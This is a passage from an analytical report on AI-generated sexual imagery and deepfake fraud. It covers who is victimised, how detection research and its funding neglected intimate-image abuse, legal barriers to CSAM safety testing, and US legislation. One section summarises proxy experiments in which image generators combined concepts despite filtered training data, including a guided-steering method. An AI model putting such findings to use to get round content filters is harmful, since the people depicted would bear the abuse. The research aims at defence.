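The evidence that most victims are now private individuals is stronger than the evidence about their sex. The survey's rate of seven per cent would mean more than 20 million victims among adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Even if the survey overstated the rate tenfold, there would still be more victims than there are celebrities in those countries.

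Celebrities are still targets. In the 2023 survey, 6.2% of respondents said they had watched deepfake pornography of a celebrity, and 2.9% said they had watched some of an ordinary person. But a perpetrator now needs only one photograph of the victim, rather than the hundreds the first Reddit users needed, and most people have posted at least one on social media.

*Traces of Abuse* identifies current and former partners as the most common perpetrators of image abuse, though friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers commit it too. This finding covers image abuse in general. AI may have increased the share of perpetrators who are classmates or colleagues, because making a fake doesn't require access to a real intimate picture. The South Korean school cases fit that pattern, as does a case Stephan describes, in which an Australian civil servant made fake nudes of at least 16 colleagues and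 kept them on his or her phone. Police told the victims that they could not bring charges without evidence that the images had been distributed.

For teenagers, the best recent figures come from a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* reports that AI featured in more than a quarter of the cases of image-based child sexual abuse recorded in the survey. The Australian politician Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual* (2026) reports that at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI or had a close friend who had. Including close friends raises that figure considerably. If each teenager has five close friends and cases occur independently, a victimisation rate of only 0.7% would produce the same result.

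### Who loses money to fraud

Fraud also harms mostly private individuals, though some companies, such as Arup, have been victims too. Fake investment advertisements use a famous person's face, but members of the public lose their savings to them. In voice-clone calls, the relative whose voice is cloned and the person who pays are usually both private individuals.

Published figures give more detail on these victims' age than on their sex. If AARP's estimate of $352 million in losses among older adults covers the same complaints as the FBI's total of $893 million, older adults bore about 39% of the recorded AI-related losses in 2025. That share is large, but the familiar case of a deceived grandparent would still account for less than half of the money lost.

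Sextortion is partly fraud and partly sexual abuse. Policing Insight describes an Australian government campaign, aimed primarily at men, that uses AI-generated videos of attractive women trying to lure them into financial scams. In such a scam, the AI image may show a woman who doesn't exist, while any intimate picture the victim sends back is real. An audit of fakes would then miss the man who paid, because it would record only the synthetic woman.

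### Women in politics

Stephan collected 100 cases from 14 countries in which somebody targeted a politician or public official with fake sexual images. Three of the targets were men. Most of the cases date from 2022 or later, although at least 21 involved older tools such as Photoshop. The collection relies on English-language reports, so it is poor evidence of how common the practice is in any country, but it gives a good idea of what the attacks look like.

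At least 42 of the attacks came at politically important moments, including campaigns and the last weeks before a vote. Stephan takes this timing as a sign of deliberate political interference. That may be right, but journalists also pay more attention to candidates during campaigns, so attacks at other times could easily go unreported.

Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, was weeks away from the 2022 election when a pornographic video with her face in it spread on WhatsApp. She had to choose between denying it at once, which would tell more voters that it existed, and waiting until after the vote. Before the 2016 American election, an account belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency posted a video falsely said to show Hillary Clinton in a sex act. A copy later drew 250,000 views on a pornography site. The forecasters of 2019 were worried about foreign states using fake videos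 to influence elections, but their examples did not include sexual videos.

Many of the fakes were crude, but Stephan argues that this hardly mattered because their makers wanted to demean the women more than to deceive anyone. Still, months after doctored nude pictures of the Ukrainian parliamentarian Svitlana Zalishchuk appeared online, a journalist asked her whether she had really run naked through Kyiv. Some people had evidently taken the story seriously, so the fakes harmed her by deceiving people as well as by demeaning her.

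Such attacks can also affect who holds office without changing any votes. Sabrina Javellana was a city commissioner in Florida when she discovered sexual fakes of herself made from photographs on her personal Instagram account. She made her accounts private, changed how she dressed in public and stopped walking alone at night. She decided not to run again, although she was confident of winning. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that it is hard to persuade voters with fakes doesn't apply to her case, because the images kept her off the ballot.

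It is unclear how often this happens. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, which found that 22% of women politicians affected by digital violence had considered leaving politics altogether. That figure covers threats and insults as well as fakes, and many of the women who considered leaving will have stayed.

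## Did research and its funding follow the harm?

Researchers who build deepfake detectors have published almost nothing designed for sexual images. Two reviews from 2026 reached that conclusion by different methods, and it holds despite the flaws in both. Funding is harder to judge because nobody has added up what governments, companies and foundations spend on sexual image abuse, although several large programmes for detection and election work have published figures.

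### A count of 438 papers

Raza ran 40 keyword searches in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, and found 13,159 records. Filters for subject, quality, citations and date reduced these to 3,124. Raza then kept only papers from approved journals and conferences and preprints with at least five citations, which left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025.

A program sorted them. It looked for set phrases in each title and abstract, gave every match between one and four points, and assigned the paper to whichever threat scored highest. Forty-nine papers, including surveys and work on watermarks, went into a residual category. The other 389 split as follows:

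| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap or talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| NCII made by peers, including AI-generated CSAM | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes that people pass on in private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live fakes in phone or video calls | 0 | 0% |

Raza sorted 13 widely cited benchmarks in the same way. Ten covered fake faces, three covered fakes that combine sound and video, and none covered NCII or live calls.

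According to Raza, nearly all of the 111 audio papers test software on finished recordings, as a bank might when it checks a caller's voice against a stored sample. A parent targeted by a voice-clone scam needs an answer within seconds, over a phone line that compresses the sound and distorts the traces a detector relies on. Raza found no paper designed for those conditions.

The "public-figure" label is the weakest part of the count. Raza mentions public figures or celebrities in describing only two of the ten face benchmarks. Three others used actors, and the remaining five have no stated connection to fame. Yet the sorting rules count a paper that relies mainly on almost any of these benchmarks as research on public figures, even if it tested a general-purpose detector on paid actors. The 71% is therefore good evidence that the field concentrated on faces, but not that it concentrated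 on politicians.

Detectors trained to spot fake faces might still help against face-swapped pornography. They seem less useful against nudify apps, which keep the victim's real face and generate a fake body. Raza searched the 438 papers and found none that trained a detector on a face benchmark and then tested it on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), live calls or private messages. Even when researchers tested a detector on a different set of fake faces from the one it was trained on, its accuracy usually dropped considerably.

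Raza did not check the program's labels against a sample sorted by hand. Raza defends the labels on the grounds that the program settled every tie in favour of the rarer category, which should push borderline papers away from public-figure video. That doesn't help when the list of phrases is at fault, because a paper on a general-purpose detector may match so many face-related phrases that no tie arises. When Raza assumed that every doubtful label was wrong, the public-figure share fell to about half but was still the largest.

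Raza admits that the count also has thin coverage of computer security and of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. According to the main text, the leading conferences in both fields pass the filter for approved venues, but the appendix lists only some of the security conferences and leaves out CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

Those fields have studied sexual deepfakes. Qiwei and colleagues cite two papers from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, one on the Mr. Deepfakes forum and one on nudify apps, and a paper from the 2025 CHI conference on how teachers see the problem. All three investigate the abuse rather than offer a way to detect it. A search for the word "deepfake" could also miss research on how to stop an image generator from producing abuse material, because that research may never use the word.

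None of this comes close to closing the gap. The count included one NCII paper. Even if it missed 20 others, the total would be 21 out of 409, or about 5%.

### Thirty-nine influential papers

Qiwei and colleagues studied a smaller set of papers, but read the papers themselves. They searched Google Scholar for work on detecting or watermarking fake images from 2020 to 2025, which gave 965 results. They kept the 379 that were from six leading conferences, were preprints, or had appeared elsewhere and had more than 80 citations. They then took the 100 most cited and removed those on unrelated subjects, such as using image models to find tumours or cracks in steel. Of the 39 that remained, 34 never mentioned sexual imagery, five mentioned it in passing, and none presented a defence designed for it.

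Reading the papers avoids the problems of automatic sorting, but the search that found them is biased. Its terms all concern detecting, recognising or watermarking fakes, so it could easily miss methods that prevent fakes from being made. Ranking by citations also favours older papers, since a defence published in 2025 has had little time to collect citations. Even if the 39 papers had been a random sample, finding none that addressed NCII would be compatible with up to about 7% of the literature addressing it.

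Both reviews find that little detection research deals with NCII, and their agreement is more convincing because they have different weaknesses. Raza's review covers hundreds of papers but may have mislabelled many of them, while Qiwei and colleagues' covers few but is unlikely to have missed a paper's main subject.

### Comparing papers with harm

Both reviews claim too much when they compare their counts of papers with the harm. Qiwei and colleagues write that NCII likely makes up more than half of all use of generative AI, and cite three sources. The two most recent, by Bouchaud and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, examined pictures that Grok posted on X around New Year 2026, during a surge in this abuse. Neither established how many of the people shown had consented. The third, a 2023 report by the company Security Hero, estimated that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.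 That figure covers only deepfake videos and leaves out other uses of generative AI, such as the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use to write emails or code. Qiwei and colleagues' claim is almost certainly false, though their count of papers doesn't depend on it.

Raza plots papers on public figures against AI-generated abuse videos and fraud complaints, and argues that the gap is widening because the harms are growing faster. Raza's online summary compares 75 papers from 2024 with 3,443 abuse videos and 22,364 complaints from 2025. But there is no correct number of papers per video. The growth rates aren't comparable either, since the number of videos rose 265-fold in a year from 13. No research field could grow that fast or would need to, because one good method can deal with thousands of videos. Raza also puts losses from synthetic-media fraud "in the billions", but the FBI's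 first separate total for AI-related fraud was $893 million.

A cruder comparison is more persuasive. NCII accounts for one of the 389 papers in Raza's count, or about 0.26% of the effort. The ratio *w* would reach 1 only if NCII caused no more than 0.26% of the harm from deepfakes. Its share of recorded dollar losses may be that small, but its share of the number of fakes is far larger, as is its share of the people affected in every survey.

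Detection researchers can reasonably defend working on problems other than fake nudes if proving that a nude is fake does little for the woman in it. The criticism should then be that so much talent and money went into detection.

Qiwei and colleagues accept much of this. They want researchers to develop other defences, such as adding invisible noise to a photograph so that an editing model fails to alter it properly. Simple steps such as enlarging the picture can defeat the noise, but Qiwei and colleagues argue that it only needs to be a nuisance, since many perpetrators are teenagers or former partners who lack the skill or patience to get round it.

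Raza would rather adapt detection to the victim's situation. Software on the victim's phone could compare a suspicious picture with a few ordinary photographs, so that nothing intimate has to leave the phone, and then send the result to a removal service. The two reviews identify the same gap but propose different remedies, and neither has evidence that its remedy would reduce abuse.

### Benchmarks and careers

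Raza attributes the gap mainly to benchmarks, which make some subjects much easier to publish on than others. A student who builds a detector for fake faces can test it on FaceForensics++, the best-known benchmark in the field. Reviewers will recognise the dataset, the scoring rule and the rival methods, so they can see at once whether the new detector is better. A student who wants to detect scam calls has to collect recordings, invent a fair test, find something to compare the results with and then defend these choices to sceptical reviewers. Most students with three years of funding will choose to work on fake faces, even if they know that scam calls do more damage.

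The history of audio research fits this account. Voice authentication researchers have run shared tests called ASVspoof since 2015, and audio is the only subject besides faces with a substantial number of papers. (ASVspoof is missing from Raza's list of 13 benchmarks because audio researchers call their subject "anti-spoofing" rather than deepfake detection.) This account would also explain why so much of the audio work concerns finished recordings, which the ASVspoof tests supply.

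Raza goes further and calls the lack of benchmarks the direct cause of the lack of papers. That is harder to establish, because researchers also build benchmarks for problems they already want to study. If something else discouraged them from studying NCII, both benchmarks and papers would be scarce without one causing the other. Publishing an NCII benchmark and seeing whether papers follow would test the claim. Raza suggests making one with consenting adults, or leaving the images with a platform that runs each team's software and returns only the scores.

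Embarrassment may be one reason researchers were put off. Qiwei and colleagues describe reviewers uncomfortable with sexual subjects, weak support from institutions and doubts about whether such work can be published. They point out that algorithmic fairness was a fringe topic a decade ago. It became respectable after a few influential papers and the founding of two dedicated conferences in 2018. But fairness researchers could share their data and test commercial systems without breaking the law.

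The same system of publication and prestige rewarded the techniques that abusers now use. Leading conferences published the methods for swapping faces, filling in part of a picture and training a model to reproduce one person from a few photographs. A study that Qiwei and colleagues cite found members of Mr. Deepfakes sharing links to free software whose documentation refers to 43 academic papers. Qiwei and colleagues want researchers to restrict access to the methods that best copy a person's likeness. That would slow new abusers somewhat, but it would not affect the many tools that people have already downloaded.

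### What researchers may legally do

Research on CSAM faces much more serious obstacles than reviewers' taste. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out who may legally do what, mainly under American law. Three of the team's eight members work at Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection software, and the other five work at Carnegie Mellon University.

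| | General public | AI companies | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View or hold CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Use digital fingerprints of known images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM to test a model | No | No | No | Yes |

University researchers have no general exemption from the laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so they can't download a collection of it, as they would download FaceForensics++, or publish one for others to use. The usual way to test a safeguard is to try to break it, but asking a model for CSAM and getting it is a crime in the United States. Only the police may run such a test, and Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or the technical skill. Even organisations with lawful access to CSAM have no public benchmark for comparing their tools.

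Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes. Kale and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on images of children and separate images of adult nudity can combine the two, even if its training data contains no CSAM. They trained small image generators on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of people with other hair colours who wore glasses. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, the models produced blonde people in glasses about 0.1% of the time, and with 1,000 pictures, about 1.5%.

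A determined user could do much better. In a second test, with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards one feature for the first part of the process and then towards the other. About 9% of the results combined both features with just 64 pictures of glasses, and 27% did with 250 pictures.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, also used glasses to stand in for nudity, but came closer to the real problem by testing whether a model could depict children wearing them. According to Kale and colleagues, it could, even after 94% of the pictures of children were removed from its training data. Both results suggest that deleting most of the risky images does not make a model safe.

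The exact thresholds may not carry over from glasses to nudity, though, because glasses are a small object on the face and nudity involves the whole body. Checking them would require tests on the actual material, which almost no one is allowed to do.

The restrictions also stop law-abiding researchers from collecting CSAM, while offenders collect it and train their own models on it. Kale and colleagues report that some of the huge datasets used to train popular image generators contained CSAM, because developers had copied pictures from the web with little checking. They still consider the restrictions necessary because every copy of an abuse image harms the child in it again. Viewing such material can also traumatise researchers.

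Britain is trying to open a narrow legal route for testing whether AI models can produce CSAM, NCII or extreme pornography. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, proposed a defence for people who do this testing. A memorandum on the bill, published by the UK Parliament, explains that developers otherwise can't tell when their safeguards fail. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* says that technology companies and child-safety charities could become "authorised testers". The United States has no equivalent measure. Parliament passed the British one in 2026, but Mai and colleagues wrote in November that it was not yet in operation.

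Mai and colleagues call research on these questions "currently sparse", which they also blame on the law and the strain on researchers. They add that even with permission to test, researchers would have trouble reporting what they found. When security researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they warn the manufacturer privately and publish once it has fixed the problem. The operators of a nudify service don't want to fix anything, so a researcher who reports a way round a safeguard may be helping them.

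The law explains much less about adult NCII. Adults can consent to appear in a dataset, as paid actors have done for face-swap research. According to Mai and colleagues, US federal law forbids distributing NCII but not creating it, so a careful US laboratory has more freedom than it would with CSAM. The legal barrier also can't explain why the 34 influential papers never mention sexual imagery, since a paper's introduction can lawfully state that most deepfake videos are pornographic. The researchers either did not know this fact or did not think it relevant to their work.

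### Military money

The American military was the largest early funder of detection research, and its plans predate deepfakes. DARPA published *Media Forensics (MediFor)*, a call for research proposals, on 29 September 2015, more than two years before a Reddit user gave deepfakes their name. It wanted software that could automatically assess whether someone had altered a picture or video. On its *MediFor* page, DARPA says that almost anyone can now manipulate images, and gives propaganda and misinformation campaigns as examples of hostile use.

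DARPA could not have overlooked AI face-swaps in 2015, because they did not exist yet. But the researchers, tools and assumptions were already in place when the Reddit videos appeared, and it was natural to treat those videos as a new kind of manipulated image. Military money from DARPA also helped pay for FaceForensics++, the benchmark that later made fake faces the easy research topic for students.

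Timing doesn't excuse the focus of the successor programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts SemaFor presolicitation* reports that DARPA announced it on 23 August 2019. Two months earlier, Danielle Citron had told Congress about the attack on Rana Ayyub, and DeepNude had gone on sale. DARPA's stated aim was still to defend against large-scale disinformation.

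SemaFor looked for errors in meaning, such as earrings that don't match, as well as statistical traces. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* page argues that a forger has to get every detail right, while a defender needs to find only one or a few mistakes. Part of the programme tried to judge whether someone had made a fake maliciously. That is closer to the question that matters for NCII, which is whether the person shown agreed to be shown that way, but software can't tell that from a picture.

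Futurism reported in 2018 that DARPA had spent $68 million on digital forensics in two years. That figure comes from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, not a budget document, and covers only part of MediFor and none of SemaFor. ExecutiveBiz's *SRI International Selected to Participate in DARPA's Semantic Forensics Research Project* reports one SemaFor contract worth up to $11 million over four years. SRI was one of several contractors, so the whole programme must have cost considerably more.

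No civilian agency spent a comparable sum on harms to the people in the pictures, which left DARPA with a great deal of influence over what detection research was about. That is a fairer criticism than faulting a military research agency for preparing against foreign propaganda. DARPA has since tried to spread the results more widely. Its *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) announced efforts to get the tools into industry and government, and its *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) describes an agreement under which the non-profit Digital Safety Research Institute is continuing the work.

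### Companies, science agencies and foundations

Other funders have announced sums of their own:

| Funder and programme | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Deepfake Detection Challenge | 2019 | More than $10 million | A dataset, research partnerships and prizes for detecting fake video |
| US National Science Foundation, trust and authenticity programme | 2021–2022 | About $39 million | Tools against misinformation and other online deception |
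| Microsoft and OpenAI, Societal Resilience Fund | 2024 | $2 million | AI education for voters and vulnerable groups |
| Open Philanthropy, call for technical AI safety research | 2025 | About $40 million | Safety of advanced AI models |

These amounts cover different periods and kinds of cost, so adding or ranking them would mean little. Addressing NCII was not the main purpose of any of the four programmes.

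Facebook's challenge shows how money and benchmarks reinforce each other. The company paid more than 3,000 actors to be filmed, swapped their faces and released over 100,000 clips. More than 2,000 people entered the competition. The best detector correctly classified about 83% of the public test videos but only 65% of videos the entrants had not seen. Guessing would have scored 50%. The detectors were not ready for use, but the clips became one of the 13 benchmarks on Raza's list and gave later researchers a reason to keep working on faces.

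The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, took a wider view of deception. Six teams received the programme's largest grants, of about $5 million each. One set up support for journalists and experts who face harassment online, and another taught older people to recognise scams. Both projects are closer to the harms that later dominated than a reader might expect from the word "misinformation".

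The NSF has also funded research on sexual imagery. It supported the review by Qiwei and colleagues and part of the work by Creţu and colleagues, whose other funders included armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. So public funders, including a military one, were willing to pay for such work when researchers proposed it. It is unclear how often researchers made such proposals. Nobody seems to have sorted the NSF's public awards by harm, as Raza sorted papers.

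In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the NSF began to cancel grants it said no longer fitted its priorities. It said it would stop supporting diversity programmes and research on misinformation, arguing that such research could be used to restrict free speech. Within weeks it had cancelled hundreds of grants, most of them on diversity or education. The agency gave no separate total for misinformation grants.

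These cuts show a weakness in measuring priorities by share of funding. If the NSF cancels research on election fakes and keeps one small NCII project, NCII's share of the remaining money rises, although the project receives no more than before. The cuts may even hurt that project, since the same laboratories often study both subjects.

The Microsoft and OpenAI fund was small, and its purpose reflected election-year fears. Its first recipients included International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports elections, and the coalition behind a technical standard for recording where images come from. It also funded an AARP affiliate that teaches older adults about technology, which might help some of them avoid fraud.

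Philanthropists who worry about catastrophic AI risk had a different agenda. The best known, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), listed 21 research areas in its 2025 call, such as attacks that get round a model's safeguards and deceptive behaviour by language models. None was specifically about sexual imagery, but the work may overlap with efforts to prevent it. For example, the list included methods for making a model reliably forget something, which Kale and colleagues name as one of 15 problems that researchers need to solve to keep models from producing CSAM.

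The overlap is limited. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse imagery comes from models that anyone can download and modify. A safeguard that works only while a company controls the model is of little use against such imagery. They prioritize models that resist harmful retraining, and they want governments to tell grant-making bodies to give child safety higher priority.

### Money for victims

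Much of the help that victims get comes from organisations outside research laboratories, so it doesn't appear in research budgets. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline has relied on government money since 2015. The charity that runs it, SWGfL, launched StopNCII in 2021 with support from Meta. StopNCII's software turns an intimate picture selected by the victim into a short digital fingerprint on the victim's own phone or computer. Only the fingerprint goes to the participating platforms, which can use it to find and block matching copies.

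This method works equally well for real and fake pictures because it doesn't need to tell them apart. It is also older and simpler than most methods in the detection papers. But it requires the victim to have a copy of the picture and the platform to take part, and it can't stop a perpetrator who generates a new fake each time. Spending a few million dollars to enrol more platforms might help victims more than spending the same amount on a better detector, though nobody has tested this.

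Services that protect children have far more money. The US Justice Department gives the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly for work that long predates generative AI. Meta also paid to launch the centre's service for removing sexual images of minors. So governments were funding child protection while they prepared for election fakes. But it is hard to tell what share of a hotline's budget goes on AI-generated material, because the same analysts deal with every kind of report.

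No published total for spending on adult NCII combines helplines, removal services, research grants and platforms' safety teams, and companies rarely disclose what those teams cost. Comparing DARPA's $68 million with the budget of one British helpline would be misleading, because it would set a large country's military research against a single charity's phone line. The available figures show that funders who announced large programmes on synthetic media usually had deception in mind, but not how much less was spent in total on helping the people depicted.

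## What did legislatures pass, and in what order?

American states began passing laws against sexual deepfakes as early as laws against election deepfakes, and by the end of 2021 more states had laws against sexual deepfakes. Congress has passed a law on sexual images but none on election deepfakes. The complaint that politics came first fits military research budgets fairly well, but not American statutes. It fits the European Union better, because the EU's AI Act at first treated deepfakes as something to label.

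### The count in the American states

In early 2019, Virginia became the first to act when it added computer-made images to its existing law against "revenge porn". Texas passed a law on election deepfakes in June, and California passed one law on sexual deepfakes and another on election deepfakes in October.

The election figures below come from Public Citizen's *Tracker* of state election laws, which dates every bill. Each state enters the count when it passes its first law. The figures for sexual deepfakes up to 2023 come from MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, which may leave some laws out. Those for later years come from Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* and *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

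| By the end of | States that had passed an election deepfake law | States that had passed a sexual deepfake law |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 or more |
| 2021 | 2 | 4 or more |
| 2022 | 2 | 4 or more |
| 2023 | 5 | 9 or more |
| 2024 | 21 | 32 |
| 2025 | 28 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 33 | 46 or more |

Two of the 33 election laws no longer apply, because Massachusetts let its law expire and a court struck down Hawaii's. *Deepfakes in Elections* (Underhill and Kuckuk, 2025), a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures, independently listed 23 states with election deepfake laws in April 2025. The tracker's dates give the same number for that month if Massachusetts is excluded.

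Ballotpedia's count of 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes includes laws that protect only children, so it could overstate how many states protect adult women. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of laws on intimate deepfakes records who each bill covers. In October 2025 it also listed 46 states with a law, and 44 of them had at least one that covered adults. The other two, Mississippi and West Virginia, protected only children. Even without those two, more states had laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes.

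A count of bills introduced suggests the opposite. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a report based on a database of state AI bills, found about 130 bills on elections and only about 40 on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). But it sorted bills by words in their titles, and a bill that adds a phrase to a revenge porn statute may not mention deepfakes in its title. Public Citizen had found 136 proposals in 39 states when it launched its tracker of intimate deepfake laws. The CAID report also says that Michigan had introduced no deepfake bills, although the state has passed laws on both election deepfakes and intimate deepfakes.

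The evidence is stronger that campaigners noticed elections first. Public Citizen (2023) launched its election tracker in November 2023 and its tracker for intimate deepfakes later, when 23 states already had laws on them.

Minnesota dealt with both subjects in a single bill in 2023, as did Arizona and New Hampshire in 2024. New York's 2024 budget covered them in subparts A and B of the same section. In these four states, worries about elections may have helped the sexual provisions pass, or the reverse.

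Sexual deepfake laws spread faster partly because they were easy to write. Most states already banned sharing real intimate photographs without consent, and MultiState describes legislators amending those statutes to cover fakes. Few states had an election law they could extend in the same way.

Laws against computer-generated sexual images of children predate generative AI by decades. Congress added computer-generated images to the federal definition of child pornography in 1996. The Supreme Court found parts of that law too broad in 2002, and a year later Congress passed a narrower version that covers images "indistinguishable" from those of a real child. Some states have had similar wording since the 1990s. Ballotpedia's figures start in 2019, so they include none of these laws.

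For adults, the more serious criticism of the states is that they were slow. Four years after Reddit users began posting face-swapped pornography, only a handful of states had acted. States passed 174 deepfake laws of all kinds between 2019 and July 2025, 82% of them in 2024 or 2025.

States also kept passing laws on election deepfakes after the threat had not materialised. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) notes that 25 states were considering new proposals in 2025. Seven more states passed their first such law that year, but Ballotpedia counted 42 new laws on sexual deepfakes in the first half of 2025 and eight on political ones.

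### Penalties, remedies and platforms

The two kinds of law work quite differently:

| | Election deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| What is usually illegal | Deceptive media about a candidate, often only in the 90 days before a vote | Sharing the image without consent, at any time |
| Does a label help? | In most states, yes | Not under California's 2019 law |
| Typical sanctions | Fines, court orders to take the media down, sometimes prison | Prison in some states, damages in others |
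| Duties on platforms | Most states exempt them | Removal within 48 hours under federal law, plus a few state duties |

Penalties for election deepfakes are mostly modest. Underhill and Kuckuk report criminal fines of $500 to $10,000 and prison terms of up to one year in Texas, or up to five years in Mississippi if the person intends to incite violence. New Mexico can impose a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Colorado's penalty is 10% of what the advertiser spent promoting the deepfake, which makes more sense than a fixed amount for a campaign with millions to spend. A few states, including Texas and Minnesota, ban deceptive fakes near an election even if they are labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Maryland, which passed its law in 2026.

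California and Illinois first gave victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue, without creating a criminal penalty, whereas Texas, New York and Minnesota created criminal offences. A right to sue is of little use to a victim who cannot identify the maker or afford a lawyer. Victims don't have to pay for a criminal prosecution, but it depends on the police being willing to investigate.

Nearly all these laws target the person who makes or shares the image. Public Citizen's October 2025 list of enacted laws on intimate deepfakes marks only two, one in California and one in Florida, as imposing requirements on platforms. MultiState (2025) expected 2026 bills to also cover AI companies, payment processors and hosting services.

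Minnesota went furthest, with a 2026 law that prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users create a realistic image that adds an intimate body part to a photograph of an identifiable person. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The law took effect on 1 August but was on hold by early October because Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged it in court.

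### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, even when it is false. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government generally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. California's election laws had trouble meeting the second requirement, which lawyers call narrow tailoring.

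In September 2024 California passed AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election media for 120 days before a vote and sometimes 60 days afterwards. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, sued the day the governor signed it. Two weeks later Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of it. He accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks, but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it also restricted humour. In August 2025 he blocked it permanently, and the state appealed.

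A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label such media. Mendez stopped the state from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble because it conflicted with Section 230. That 1996 federal law generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

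Laws on intimate images have fared better in court. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois in 2019, and of Minnesota in 2020, upheld bans on sharing real intimate photographs without consent. The usual American answer to a political lie is more speech, since a candidate can deny it and voters can judge, but a denial does much less to help a woman shown in a nude picture. Legislators can also draw a fairly clear line at consent, whereas courts have to decide case by case whether a political video is satire.

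Those rulings concerned real photographs, which reveal something private. Because a fake does not, its victim has to rely on an argument like Danielle Citron's 2019 one about sexual privacy, which courts have had much less opportunity to rule on.

Laws on sexual deepfakes also face court challenges, as the Minnesota case shows. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, reports that the federal Justice Department supported xAI's challenge. A district judge nonetheless left the law in force in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps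 but considers the law far too broad. A ban on a tool is easier to challenge than a ban on publishing a particular picture, because it may also stop people making pictures that harm nobody.

### Congress

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a child. The act also requires platforms to offer a way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide from the law firm Orrick, says it is unclear what "reasonable" means.

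The removal duty is well suited to addressing harm to the person shown, because it applies whether the picture is real or fake. But someone has to find the picture before it can be removed, and the duty doesn't affect images that stay on the maker's phone.

Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) soon sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, accusing them of having no procedure for requesting removal. They could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not ban nudify tools as such, so a company that added a working complaints form and answered requests in time might satisfy the removal duty and keep offering its tools.

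In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that ignored them (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, FTC, 2026), and it does not seem to have sued any platform under the Act yet. Criminal enforcement has gone further. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison that month. His crimes included threats of violence and real as well as AI-generated images, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for a deepfake alone.

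Victims cannot sue under the Act, as Rosen (2025) points out. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, or who asked for one and received it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence, and victims would have ten years to sue.

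The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok. It then stalled in the House of Representatives. On 17 November the media personality Paris Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, went to the Capitol to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not vote before this Congress ends, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

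Federal legislation on election deepfakes has made less progress. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act passed a Senate committee in May 2024, an election year, but never reached a vote of the full Senate. As of June 2026, federal law still did not regulate deepfakes in campaign advertising, according to a law firm's client alert, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

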